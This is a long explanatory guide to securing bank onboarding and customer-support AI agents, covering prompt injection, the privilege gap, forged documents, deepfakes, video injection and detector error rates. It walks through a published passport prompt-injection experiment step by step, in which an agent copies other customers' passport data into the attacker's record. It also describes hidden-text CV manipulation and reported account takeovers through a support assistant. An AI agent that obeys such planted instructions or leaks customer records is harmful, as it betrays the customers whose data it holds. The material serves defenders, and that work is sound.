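# Securing AI onboarding and support agents against manipulated inputs and tool abuse

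## What do onboarding and support agents do, and what can reach them?

An onboarding agent is an AI agent that runs some or all of the identity checks on a new customer. A support agent is an AI agent that answers customers or triages their tickets, and can act on accounts or records. Banks use onboarding agents for KYC (know your customer), the identity and risk checks that they and similar firms must make on customers. Online platforms use support agents for requests such as password resets, refunds and changes of contact details. Both kinds of agent are hard to secure because they have to read material from strangers and also have tools that open or change customer records.

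Much of this work follows rules, and ordinary software already does a good deal of it. Banks employ thousands of people to handle the cases that don't fit the rules, and now want agents to do this work. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, gives the example of a driver's licence that is close to expiring.

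### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot look up an account by itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as having four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. The agent plans a step, acts, reads the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person.

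The model has only its context to work from, which is the text it receives before it writes the next piece. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the context includes the system instructions, the tools, outside data and the message history. The company that runs the agent uses the system instructions, or system prompt, to specify what the agent may handle, what it must refuse and when it must bring in a human. Each turn of the loop adds more text to the context, so a document that the agent opened at step two is usually still there, alongside the company's instructions, when the model picks its next tool at step five.

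A tool call is a request by the model that software carries out, such as a database query or a password reset. The model writes the tool's name and arguments (a customer number, say), the software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. A common way to connect agents to tools and data is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy, and runs several clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server might let the agent search a customer database or send email.

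In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client asks the server for its list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call, and the server runs it and returns a result. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the context. It recommends, but does not require, confirmation prompts for the user and a human who can deny calls. Confirmation prompts suit programmers, but in a support chat the person asked to confirm a change is the one who requested it. If that person is an attacker, the prompt offers no protection.

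Servers that look harmless alone can also create risk when combined, such as one that only reads private records and another that only sends messages. Because people routinely mix tools from several servers, a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) treats risk as a property of the whole session.

### An onboarding case

Suppose someone opens a bank account on their phone. The applicant photographs a passport and records a short video of their face. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts the text from the passport image, and the agent sorts it into fields: name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. Other software looks for signs of forgery and compares the face in the video with the passport portrait. The agent then screens the name against sanctions lists, decides whether to approve the application, ask for more information or pass the case to an analyst, and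 writes to the customer. Real systems vary a good deal, and the table describes a simplified design in which the agent runs the whole sequence.

| Step | Input, and who supplies it | What the agent's tool can read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture | Passport photo and face video: the applicant, from a device the applicant controls | Reads the uploaded files |
| OCR | Text in the image: the applicant, or the issuing state if the passport is genuine | Reads the image; changes nothing |
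| Field extraction | OCR text: the same source | Writes fields into the customer database |
| Document and face checks | Scores: the bank's or a vendor's software, working on the applicant's images | Reads the images; returns scores |
| Sanctions screening | Lists: governments and data vendors. Name to search for: the applicant | Reads the lists |
| Decision | Earlier results, fraud signals and credit data: the bank and outside agencies | Opens, rejects or escalates the application; may read other customers' records to find duplicates |
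| Confirmation | Contact details: the applicant | Sends text to an address the applicant chose |

The applicant's material reaches nearly every row, even the sanctions lists. No applicant can edit those lists, but the applicant's document supplies the name to check, so a false name returns an accurate "no match". The last row also matters because it lets the agent send text out of the bank.

In *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Konstantin Bulatov locates the weak point between OCR and the agent. OCR software only copies the text it finds, but once a language model reads that text, the text becomes part of the context that shapes the model's next action. Bulatov concludes that language models should never handle raw documents. This conclusion suits the company where he is chief technology officer, which sells OCR, but the technical observation still holds. The consultancy BCG describes a narrower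 design, in which an agent writes a risk summary from the results of identity, sanctions, fraud and credit checks.

### A support case

Suppose a customer messages an online shop to replace the email address on their account because the old one no longer works. The agent reads the message, looks up the account, changes the address and replies.

| Step | Input, and who supplies it | What the agent's tool can read or change |
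|---|---|---|
| Message | Chat text, ticket or attachment: anyone who can open the support form | Reads the ticket |
| Account lookup | Account name: the writer. Record: the company, though customers wrote some of its fields | Reads profile, orders and past tickets, often for any customer |
| Action | Proof of identity: the login system, or only the writer's own claims if the writer is logged out | Changes the email address, resets the password or issues a refund |
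| Reply | Draft: the agent, from everything above | Sends text to the writer or posts it in a ticket thread |

Records in the company's own database can also contain hostile text, because strangers write the support tickets stored there. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Sean Park of the security firm TrendAI explains that, without an agent, such text can sit in a database row forever and do nothing. He adds that a web firewall has no reason to block it on the way in, since it looks like any other complaint.

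### Who uses them, and for what

Banks' public statements mostly describe agents that prepare work for people. Argenti told American Banker that agents built on Claude at Goldman Sachs review documents, extract names and other entities, and determine whether the bank needs another document or a separate KYC check on a co-owner. Humans remain involved in the process. OCBC reports that its subsidiary Bank of Singapore introduced an agent in 2025 that gathers evidence on where a client's wealth came from, spots gaps and prompts follow-up questions. The time needed to prepare a report fell from ten days to one hour. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* offers a ready-made KYC screener that reviews source documents and packages difficult cases for compliance staff.

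Other projects were at an earlier stage when the trade press covered them. The Swiss firm Incore Bank had finished a proof of concept that ran from data extraction to risk scoring and a compliance record, according to FStech's *Incore Bank trials agentic AI to speed up customer onboarding*. *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows* reported that JP Morgan was building an "agentic-first" system that it expected to shorten a process from up to five days to less than a minute. A human can hardly review each case at that speed, so analysts may no longer make the final decision.

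Meta's support assistant can already act on a customer's account. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was rolling out the assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). It can reset passwords and change profile and privacy settings, among other actions, though at first only on Facebook. It typically replies in under five seconds. Meta's product page *Customer support* also lists setting up two-factor authentication and changing contact information. Meta has begun offering the assistant to people who cannot log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. These people need help the most, but their identity is also the hardest to establish. Meta does not list the identity checks that come before the assistant acts. By June, hackers were claiming to have used it to take over prominent Instagram accounts, according to press coverage collected by the Business and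 Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent, for instance by typing into a support chat. Prompt injection is indirect when the instructions are in content the model reads during a task, such as a CV, a web page, a stored ticket or a scanned passport. The attacker then needs no access to the agent, only a way to add text to something it reads.

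Older software largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The solution is the parameterized query, in which the programmer fixes the structure of the command first so that the database treats whatever the user types only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models because natural language lacks SQL's grammatical separation between commands and values, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is only ever the "next token", the next fragment of text to predict.

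Developers wrap each piece of context in tags that assign it a role (system, user, the model's own output, tool result), and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. The model should treat a tool result as information and never as a command. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models keep track of those tags. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to a passage. They trained the probes on identical text in different tags, so that the probes could learn only from the tags. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening through one model. Passages of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the right tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the style of the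 text mattered more than its tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot for models that process trusted and untrusted text in one shared pipeline. One step of the proof concerns the best possible guess at whether a given internal representation came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

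error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The proof then adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects tools, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways to encode one message.

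The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not predict how often attacks work, and a model could in principle get the rate very low. The overlap is obvious for single words, since a word gets the same starting vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it, though the probe results suggest they are right. Changes to the architecture may help. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates data vectors so that they differ from instruction vectors from the start, and reports better separation. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

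Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave an agent vulnerable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still reach the arguments of a tool call when the agent obeys no outside instruction. For example, an agent following only its owner's instructions could copy a forged account number into a refund.

### The confused deputy and the privilege gap

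What an attacker gains depends on the agent's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

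The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to state which one it was using, so the fault wasn't in any single line of code. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy wanted programs to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer could then have passed the compiler only files the customer was allowed to write.

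Agents are in the same position as the compiler, with more access than the users they serve. At a bank with 100,000 customers, a customer named Ana may see only her own record. The support agent that answers her logs in to the database with a service account that can read the whole customer table. The privilege gap is the difference between what a user may do and what the agent serving that user can do, which here is 99,999 records. Ordinary access roles don't close this gap because, as Park notes, they limit which tables the agent can access but not which rows. Many databases can restrict rows as well, but someone has to set that up. The gap also applies to actions, since the agent can change every customer's email address and Ana may change only her own.

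The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification applies Hardy's distinction to identifiers, such as the reference number of a shopping basket. Under the specification, an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. This advice is sound, but it depends on who counts as the caller. If the agent presents its own service account, the check succeeds for Ana's record and everybody else's, just as it did for the compiler.

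David C doubts that anyone can repair a language model the way Tymshare could repair its compiler. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent reading Ana's message could open only Ana's record.

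### Three routes of attack

An attacker can supply false evidence, such as a forged passport, a synthetic face, or a cloned voice. The agent may follow its instructions exactly and still approve the wrong person, as a human clerk might.

An attacker can hide instructions in a document or ticket, which works because a language model reads the text. The damage can extend to every record and action the agent's tools cover, including the records of customers who never contacted the company.

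An attacker can also claim a false identity and ask the agent for an ordinary change, such as a new email address on an account. The request contains no forged image or hidden text. It succeeds when the agent can make the change and nothing confirms that the account belongs to the person asking.

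## How can a forged document, face or voice pass an identity check?

False evidence can pass an identity check without giving the agent any instructions. If the bank's software scores a forged passport as genuine, the agent approves the applicant, and no defence against prompt injection would prevent this.

Besides the document authenticity check and the face match in the onboarding case above, remote onboarding usually includes liveness detection, which tests whether the applicant's selfie shows a real person present at the camera. A company that serves customers by phone may also use speaker matching, which compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording.

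A fraudster rarely has to beat the document check, the face match and the liveness check all at once. If someone puts their own portrait on a passport in another person's name, the selfie matches the portrait and a live person is holding the phone, so only the document check can catch the fraud. If someone uses a stolen genuine passport, the document passes because it is real, but the fraudster has to present the owner's face, moving and apparently alive.

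### What each forgery has to beat

Generated and edited documents have to pass the document authenticity check, and they have become cheap. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes OnlyFake, an underground site that sold photorealistic passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. Editing one field on an image of a real document can also be enough. Editing tools still make mistakes, including mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and mismatched patches of background, and Das and colleagues found recurring errors in non-Latin scripts. Software can also compare the printed details with the machine-readable zone, the coded lines at the foot of a passport page, but this catches only forgers who changed one and not the other.

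A passport chip is much harder to fake because it holds data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, and no image editor can produce that signature. But reading the chip requires the right equipment, and Das and colleagues consider chip checks unsuitable for many remote processes.

A face swap replaces one person's face with another's in a photo or video. A swapped portrait on a document has to pass the document check, while a swapped face in a selfie video has to pass face matching and liveness detection. Face matching gives little protection against a good swap in a selfie video because the swapped face resembles the victim's.

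A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. It has to pass speaker matching and any test for live speech. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) suggests scanning submitted recordings with deepfake detectors and sending any that are flagged to a human, but warns companies not to rely on detection alone.

An attacker makes an adversarial image by calculating small changes to many pixels that push a classifier's score past the passing threshold. A person looking at the image sees nothing odd. Each pixel contributes only a little to the score, but the changes add up. The target can be the document check, the face match or the liveness test. Printing an image and photographing it again tends to blur such fine changes, so they are most useful to an attacker who can send a file straight to the software.

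### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake document, mask, photo or screen to a real camera. In video injection, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the attacker feeds fake images or video into the software in place of the camera's signal. Attackers often use a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a physical camera. They can inject a document image in the same way as a face.

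Many liveness tests look for traces of a physical fake. A photo of a screen often shows moiré, a rippling pattern caused by the screen's pixel grid interfering with the camera's. Paper is flat, and a mask has edges. An injected deepfake is fed into the system without being filmed by a camera, so it has none of these traces for a detector to find. Some tests ask the applicant to blink or turn their head, which stops a fixed recording, but software that swaps faces in real time can reproduce the applicant's movements.

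Liveness detection still helps a bit. With it in place, an attacker must fool the liveness test as well as get the forged video into the channel, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), but liveness detection isn't enough to deal with every case.

Other defences check where the video came from. The detector in *Virtual camera detection* (2025) tries to tell whether a virtual camera is in use, without relying on visual cues. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the phone's motion sensors. A handheld phone always moves a little, whereas a phone on a stand is unusually still, and an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) may report no movement. The benchmark used controlled stand-ins for attacks, so it is preliminary and doesn't measure how real injection attacks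 would fare.

Injection also scales better than presentation attacks, because an attacker who can push data into a system can repeat the process at volume. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts with the same forgery are not independent, but the calculation shows why a service should limit retries.

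### Counting the mistakes

A detector produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold that separates a pass from a fail. Two kinds of error follow:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

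For document checks, NIST calls the two error rates the document false acceptance rate and the document false rejection rate. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Researchers often report the equal error rate, where the two are equal, but a bank may well want a much stricter threshold. A more useful figure for security is the share of genuine documents rejected (BPCER) when the threshold lets through only 1% of attacks.

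None of these rates shows what share of flagged cases are forgeries, because that depends on how common forgery is. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants, 1% send forged documents, and the check misses 5% of forgeries and flags 2% of genuine applicants.

- Forgeries that pass: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50
- Forgeries flagged: 1,000 − 50 = 950
- Genuine applicants flagged: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980
- Share of flagged cases that are forged: 950 ÷ (950 + 1,980) = 950 ÷ 2,930, or about 32%

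About two out of three flagged applicants are honest, even though the check is right at least 95% of the time both for honest applicants and for those who send forgeries. If only 0.1% of applicants sent forgeries, the same check would flag 2,093 people, of whom 95 (under 5%) would have forged documents. An analyst who clears twenty honest people in a row may well approve the next one without checking carefully.

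### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection and reporting these error rates. NIST cites the 2023 edition. According to the introduction to CEN/TS 18099 (iTeh Standards, *Biometric data injection attack detection*), the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only fakes presented to the capture device. A vendor's ISO/IEC 30107-3 test result is therefore no evidence that its product resists video injection.

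The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers that missing part, in which an attacker replaces the camera's sample with another before the software extracts facial features. It describes attack methods, defences, how to plan a test and how to rate an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it requires. CEN, the European standards committee, published it in November 2024 for provisional use. Its initial term is three years, with a consultation after two on whether to make it a full European standard. Sweden's standards institute approved its own edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), in February. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*.

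ETSI, another European standards body, already requires independent testing against CEN/TS 18099 in TS 119 461, its rules for checking the identity of people who use trust services such as electronic signatures.

NIST's guidelines (SP 800-63A-4, July 2025) set numerical limits. They are mainly for US federal agencies and the identity services those agencies use, but a private bank can adopt them.

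| Check | Limit on wrong acceptance | Limit on wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Face match, one person against one document | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Presentation attack on the face check | Below 7% of impostor attacks | None given |
| Automated document check | 10% of fraudulent documents | 10% of genuine documents |

A service could meet NIST's limit for document checks and still accept one forged document in ten. The limit for face matching is a thousand times lower, but it isn't directly comparable because it applies to software mistaking two different people for one, rather than to deliberate fraud.

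To counter injection, NIST requires controls that increase confidence in the camera, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones. Services must also analyse all submitted media for signs of tampering, test their automated detectors on known forgeries and make the miss rates available to the organisations that rely on them. NIST sets no maximum error rate for injection. It recommends, but does not require, human review of automated decisions and device attestation, in which the device proves cryptographically what it is.

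### How well do detectors work?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial document checkers in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, using forgeries from its own investigations lab. Five accepted more forgeries than the DHS threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document.

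Two vendors later came forward, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their results. Microblink's software accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Incode's accepted 13.79% of forgeries but rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents, a reasonable choice if a business cares more about losing customers than about fraud. Descriptions of the test set differ. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC.

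Face matching did better in the same programme, with 10 of 16 systems meeting the thresholds. Liveness detection fell in between. DHS tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, Paravision's, met the threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. Identy's active system missed no attacks and rejected 6% of genuine users.

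Systems that check for fake faces can reject many more genuine users in low light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. They measured only how often the systems rejected genuine users, which the vendors had set to about 1%. The benchmark was a rejection rate below 3%, even on the phone with the highest rate. Seven systems met it in office light with staff helping, four when an app took the picture automatically, and one in low light. One of the nine rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light on an iPhone.

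Detectors also struggle with documents unlike those in their training data. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect digitally edited cards, the kind an attacker would inject. Teams trained their detectors on *FantasyID* (2025), a public dataset of invented ID cards with real faces. The organisers tested the detectors on other FantasyID cards and on a private set of 20,000 real documents with edited versions. The winning team's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and reaches 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.991 on the invented cards and 0.719 on the private set. The best score on the private set was 0.788. Only six of the 26 teams beat the organisers' baseline.

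The winners had also noticed that the genuine and forged training images differed in how heavily they were compressed. A detector can learn that difference instead of the signs of forgery, and then fail on images from other sources.

A separate series of competitions covers physical fakes. The *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025) had one track where all teams trained on the same synthetic images and an open track where they could choose their own data. Incode won the open track with an equal error rate of 6.36%, according to Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving gradually*. The competition ranks systems by the share of genuine documents they reject when set to miss 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks, averaged with half the weight on the 1% setting, and Incode scored 14.76% on this measure.

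Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* reports that the winner of the 2026 open track had an error rate of 68.71%, and that the same team had an error rate of 27.82% on the synthetic track. Facephi, a vendor that co-organised the competition, writes that error rates have fallen every year. That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 14.76% to 68.71% unless the test became much harder, which is possible because the organisers added passports.

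Part of the problem is that realistic public data is scarce, because privacy law keeps most real documents out of public datasets. Das and colleagues reviewed nine public datasets or families of datasets. The largest, IDNet, has 837,060 images, all synthetic. Only one, FakeIDet-db, comes from real identity documents, and it consists of small patches from the cards of 30 people in Spain. No dataset combines physical fakes, digital edits and fully generated documents. Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* describes a new contest that covers physical manipulation, AI edits and printed fakes together.

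### Can a general model check documents?

A company building an onboarding agent could have the language model judge whether a passport looks real. Das and colleagues tested this approach in June 2026. They made 140 fake ID cards with generative editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, giving 560 attack images. They added 136 images of genuine documents. They then asked GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, none of them trained for the task, for a verdict and a confidence score.

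GPT-5 accepted 37% of the fakes and rejected 6% of the genuine documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% and rejected 3%. At a threshold that let only 1% of fakes pass, GPT-5 rejected 78% of genuine documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all of them. The specialist detectors did no better at that setting. The DeepID winner, which was trained on digital edits but tested here on printed cards, accepted 25% of fakes and rejected 62% of genuine documents at its normal threshold.

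The test is small, and the four photographs of each card are not independent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are no longer the newest models, so a current model might do better, but a bank would need to test it on its own documents before relying on it.

The next table applies several of these error rates to the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, 1% of them with forged documents. It assumes that real forgeries are as hard to spot as the test ones, but nobody knows whether they are.

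| Source of the error rates | Forgeries that pass | Cases flagged | Share of flagged cases that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example (5% missed, 2% wrongly flagged) | 50 | 2,930 | 32% |
| Maximum rates that NIST allows | 100 | 10,800 | 8% |
| Microblink's software in the DHS test | 9 | 4,110 | 24% |
| Incode's software in the DHS test | 138 | 1,456 | 59% |
| GPT-5, as tested by Das and colleagues | 371 | 6,450 | 10% |

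Vendors' own statistics differ. Simonchik (2026), in *The New KYC Threat Model*, reports that Incode's newer document product detected 100% of attacks in a controlled test, against 40% for standard checks, and that attempts at AI-generated document fraud rose 9.7-fold in two years. Simonchik is an executive at Incode, which sells the product, and the post gives no counts for either figure. The product may well be better than the older one DHS tested, and an independent test could settle that too. A forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028 likewise comes from a market report that Biometric Update co-produced.

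None of the independent tests above covers cloned voices or adversarial images, so they offer no comparable error rates for either.

### When an agent replaces a fixed pipeline

In a fixed pipeline, each check returns a score, software compares it with a threshold, and an application that fails is rejected or sent to an analyst. An agent can consider all the evidence together, as Simonchik says Incode's Risk AI Agent does. NIST lists signals beyond the images that could help, such as a phone number that recently moved to a new device or many applications in a short time. Suppose the phone signal appears in 30% of the 950 forged cases in the example's queue and in 2% of the 1,980 genuine ones (invented figures again). It would flag 285 forged cases and about 40 genuine ones, so 88% of the flagged cases would be forged.

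An ordinary statistical model can also do this sum, and more predictably. An agent is better with evidence that nobody turned into a number beforehand, such as an employer's letter that contradicts the application. But an agent can also count the same evidence twice. If a virtual camera supplied both the passport image and the selfie, two good scores may share one cause, and an agent that treats them as independent will be too confident. Adding more signals can also help very little. One DeepID team added edge checks, font checks and tests of whether the dates on a card made sense, and its score rose from the baseline's 0.706 to 0.709.

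Unlike a fixed pipeline, an onboarding agent that both chats with applicants and decides their cases gives them a chance to argue against a failed check. Their explanation enters the same context as the failed score. It may be reasonable, for example that the room was dark. The results from Howard and colleagues suggest that this excuse will often be true, but the agent can't tell from the words alone, so a fraudster needs only a plausible story. None of the tests above let the applicant talk to the checker, so they don't show how often this works.

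A safer design uses software outside the model to record the failed check and block approval. The agent can ask for a better photo, within a fixed number of retries, or pass the case to a person, but it cannot turn a fail into a pass. Honest applicants still need a way to appeal, since they may be most of those who fail the check. NIST requires one and recommends offering people who fail an unattended check a "trusted referee", a trained person who handles exceptions. The referee must receive a summary of the failed fraud checks, so they don't have to rely on the applicant's account.

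The agent also shouldn't reveal which details failed a check. NIST requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. If the agent says the date of birth doesn't match the official record, a fraudster knows what to change on the next attempt.

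## How can text in an uploaded document take over an onboarding agent?

An applicant may be able to give an onboarding agent instructions by adding a few lines of text to a passport image, because the agent reads those lines in the same context as the bank's instructions. Some attackers would want other customers' data, while others would only want the agent to approve their own application. Restricting which records the agent can reach limits the data it can leak, but any agent that decides applications could still be manipulated into approving one it should reject.

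### The passport experiment

Sean Park demonstrated the theft of customer data at a security conference in San Francisco in March 2026. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from July, gives the full account. Park's team built a small know-your-customer (KYC) system. A customer uploads a passport image through a web page, and OCR software converts the image to text and stores it. An agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reads the text but never sees the image. It sorts the text into fields such as name, date of birth, document number, expiry date and issuing authority. It uses an MCP server to write these fields to a table of customer passports in a SQLite database. A web page then shows the customer the fields and asks them to confirm them, as compliance rules require.

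The attack goes through the same stages:

1. The attacker adds instructions to a passport image, in a form that OCR software can read, and uploads it like any other customer.
2. The OCR software copies the instructions along with the rest of the text.
3. The agent reads the text and treats the instructions as a requirement for processing this record. The instructions don't name any tool, so the agent works out which database calls would satisfy them.
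4. The agent reads recent passport records that belong to other customers.
5. It writes their details into the issuing authority field of the attacker's own record.
6. The confirmation page displays the attacker's record, which now contains the other customers' details.

TrendAI calls this pattern return-to-tool and also produced it in two experiments with support tickets. In the bank demonstration, the stolen data left through a page that the bank shows to every customer. Bulatov describes the agent sending the data to an external address, but TrendAI's own account has no such step. Blocking all unusual outgoing connections would therefore not have stopped the leak.

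### Why a fixed list of fields did not prevent it

The agent's instructions listed exactly which fields to fill in, and none was for other people's passports. But the list didn't restrict what the agent could write in each field. The issuing authority field has to accept ordinary text, because passports name all sorts of ministries, police departments and consulates there. Nothing in the pipeline checked the text before the agent wrote it to the database.

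Stricter checks would have helped somewhat. Software could check the issuing authority against a list of real ones and accept only dates in date fields, so those fields couldn't hold a stranger's name. But some fields must stay loose, because a surname can be almost any text. TrendAI (2026) concludes that documents can become attack surfaces even when the pipeline uses strict schemas. That is fair for a schema that is only a list of field names in a prompt, but the experiment did not test one in which software checks every value.

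The list also didn't control what the agent read. By the time the agent filled in the authority field, it had already opened the other customers' records. The agent could also write to the whole database, so an attacker blocked from one field could have tried another.

### The privilege gap as root cause

TrendAI identifies the root cause as the gap between the customer's privileges and the agent's, rather than the prompt injection. The customer could only upload a document and view the fields of one record, while the agent could query any table, read any record and write to any field. If the agent's database connection had been limited to the applicant's own record, the same instructions would have given the attacker only their own details.

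Table-level permissions could not have achieved this because, as TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* explains, the agent needs the passport table to do its job. The agent's credentials were valid throughout the passport experiment, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

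The attack needed both the injected text and the excess access, so which one to call the root cause is partly a choice. Defenders can sensibly choose the excess access, because ordinary database software can remove it, while nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in its data.

### What the 2,600 runs show

Park's team ran 200 payloads (pieces of injected text) against 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Park says the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The team classified each successful run as a full or partial data theft. TrendAI reports that most of the major vendors had at least one model that fully or partially leaked data in response to at least one payload.

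This finding shows how many vendors were affected but gives very little idea of how often the attacks worked. "Most" of four vendors means at least three, so the statement would be true even if only three of the 2,600 runs had succeeded, or about 0.1%. The real number is probably a good deal higher, but TrendAI gives no overall success rate in its text and warns that specific numbers will change with each new model.

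An average over all 200 payloads would be of limited use to a bank, because an attacker would send the payload that works best. TrendAI argues that partial successes matter as much as full ones, since a model's output varies from run to run and a payload that causes a partial leak once could cause a full leak the next time. That is plausible, although the same variation could also make a successful payload fail.

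The experiment was a proof of concept on a system that Park's team built, and no bank lost data. TrendAI sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested. The pipeline TrendAI describes also goes straight from OCR to field extraction. Most banks would check the document for forgery first, and that check might reject a passport with extra text on it.

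A bank may have no such check for other documents. TrendAI says the same technique applies to energy bills, payslips, tax returns and forms for disputing a transaction. These have no standard layout, so extra text stands out much less on them than on a passport.

### Changing the decision on one's own application

An applicant can get approved without access to anyone else's records, for example by getting the agent to overlook a missing document or rate a risky application as safe. Closing the privilege gap does not prevent this, because the agent is supposed to work on that applicant's record and decide on the application.

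Extracting fixed fields from a document may not prevent a takeover either. In the consumer-loan test in *Janus* (2026), an intake agent reduces each application to five fields: applicant, account, amount, currency and purpose. An underwriter agent then recommends approval or refusal, but it receives the original application text as well as the fields. A lender might want this because five fields can leave out something important, but it means that any instruction in the application also reaches the model that makes the recommendation.

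Researchers have measured this kind of manipulation in CV screening, where, as in onboarding, the applicant supplies the document and benefits from a favourable reading. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, paired LinkedIn profiles with job postings and asked models to rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They added text to the profiles that a human reader would not see, and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by at least one level. The test used 150 job-candidate pairs, four types of added text and four positions in the profile.

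The table gives success rates averaged over the four types of text. Each range runs from the least to the most effective position. The last column shows the results when the system instructions included a one-line rule to reject anyone trying to cheat.

| Model | Success with no defence | Success with the one-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 90.3–91.5% | 45.5–47.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 94.4–95.0% | 31.6–32.9% |
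| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 16.7–26.0% | 12.4–14.0% |
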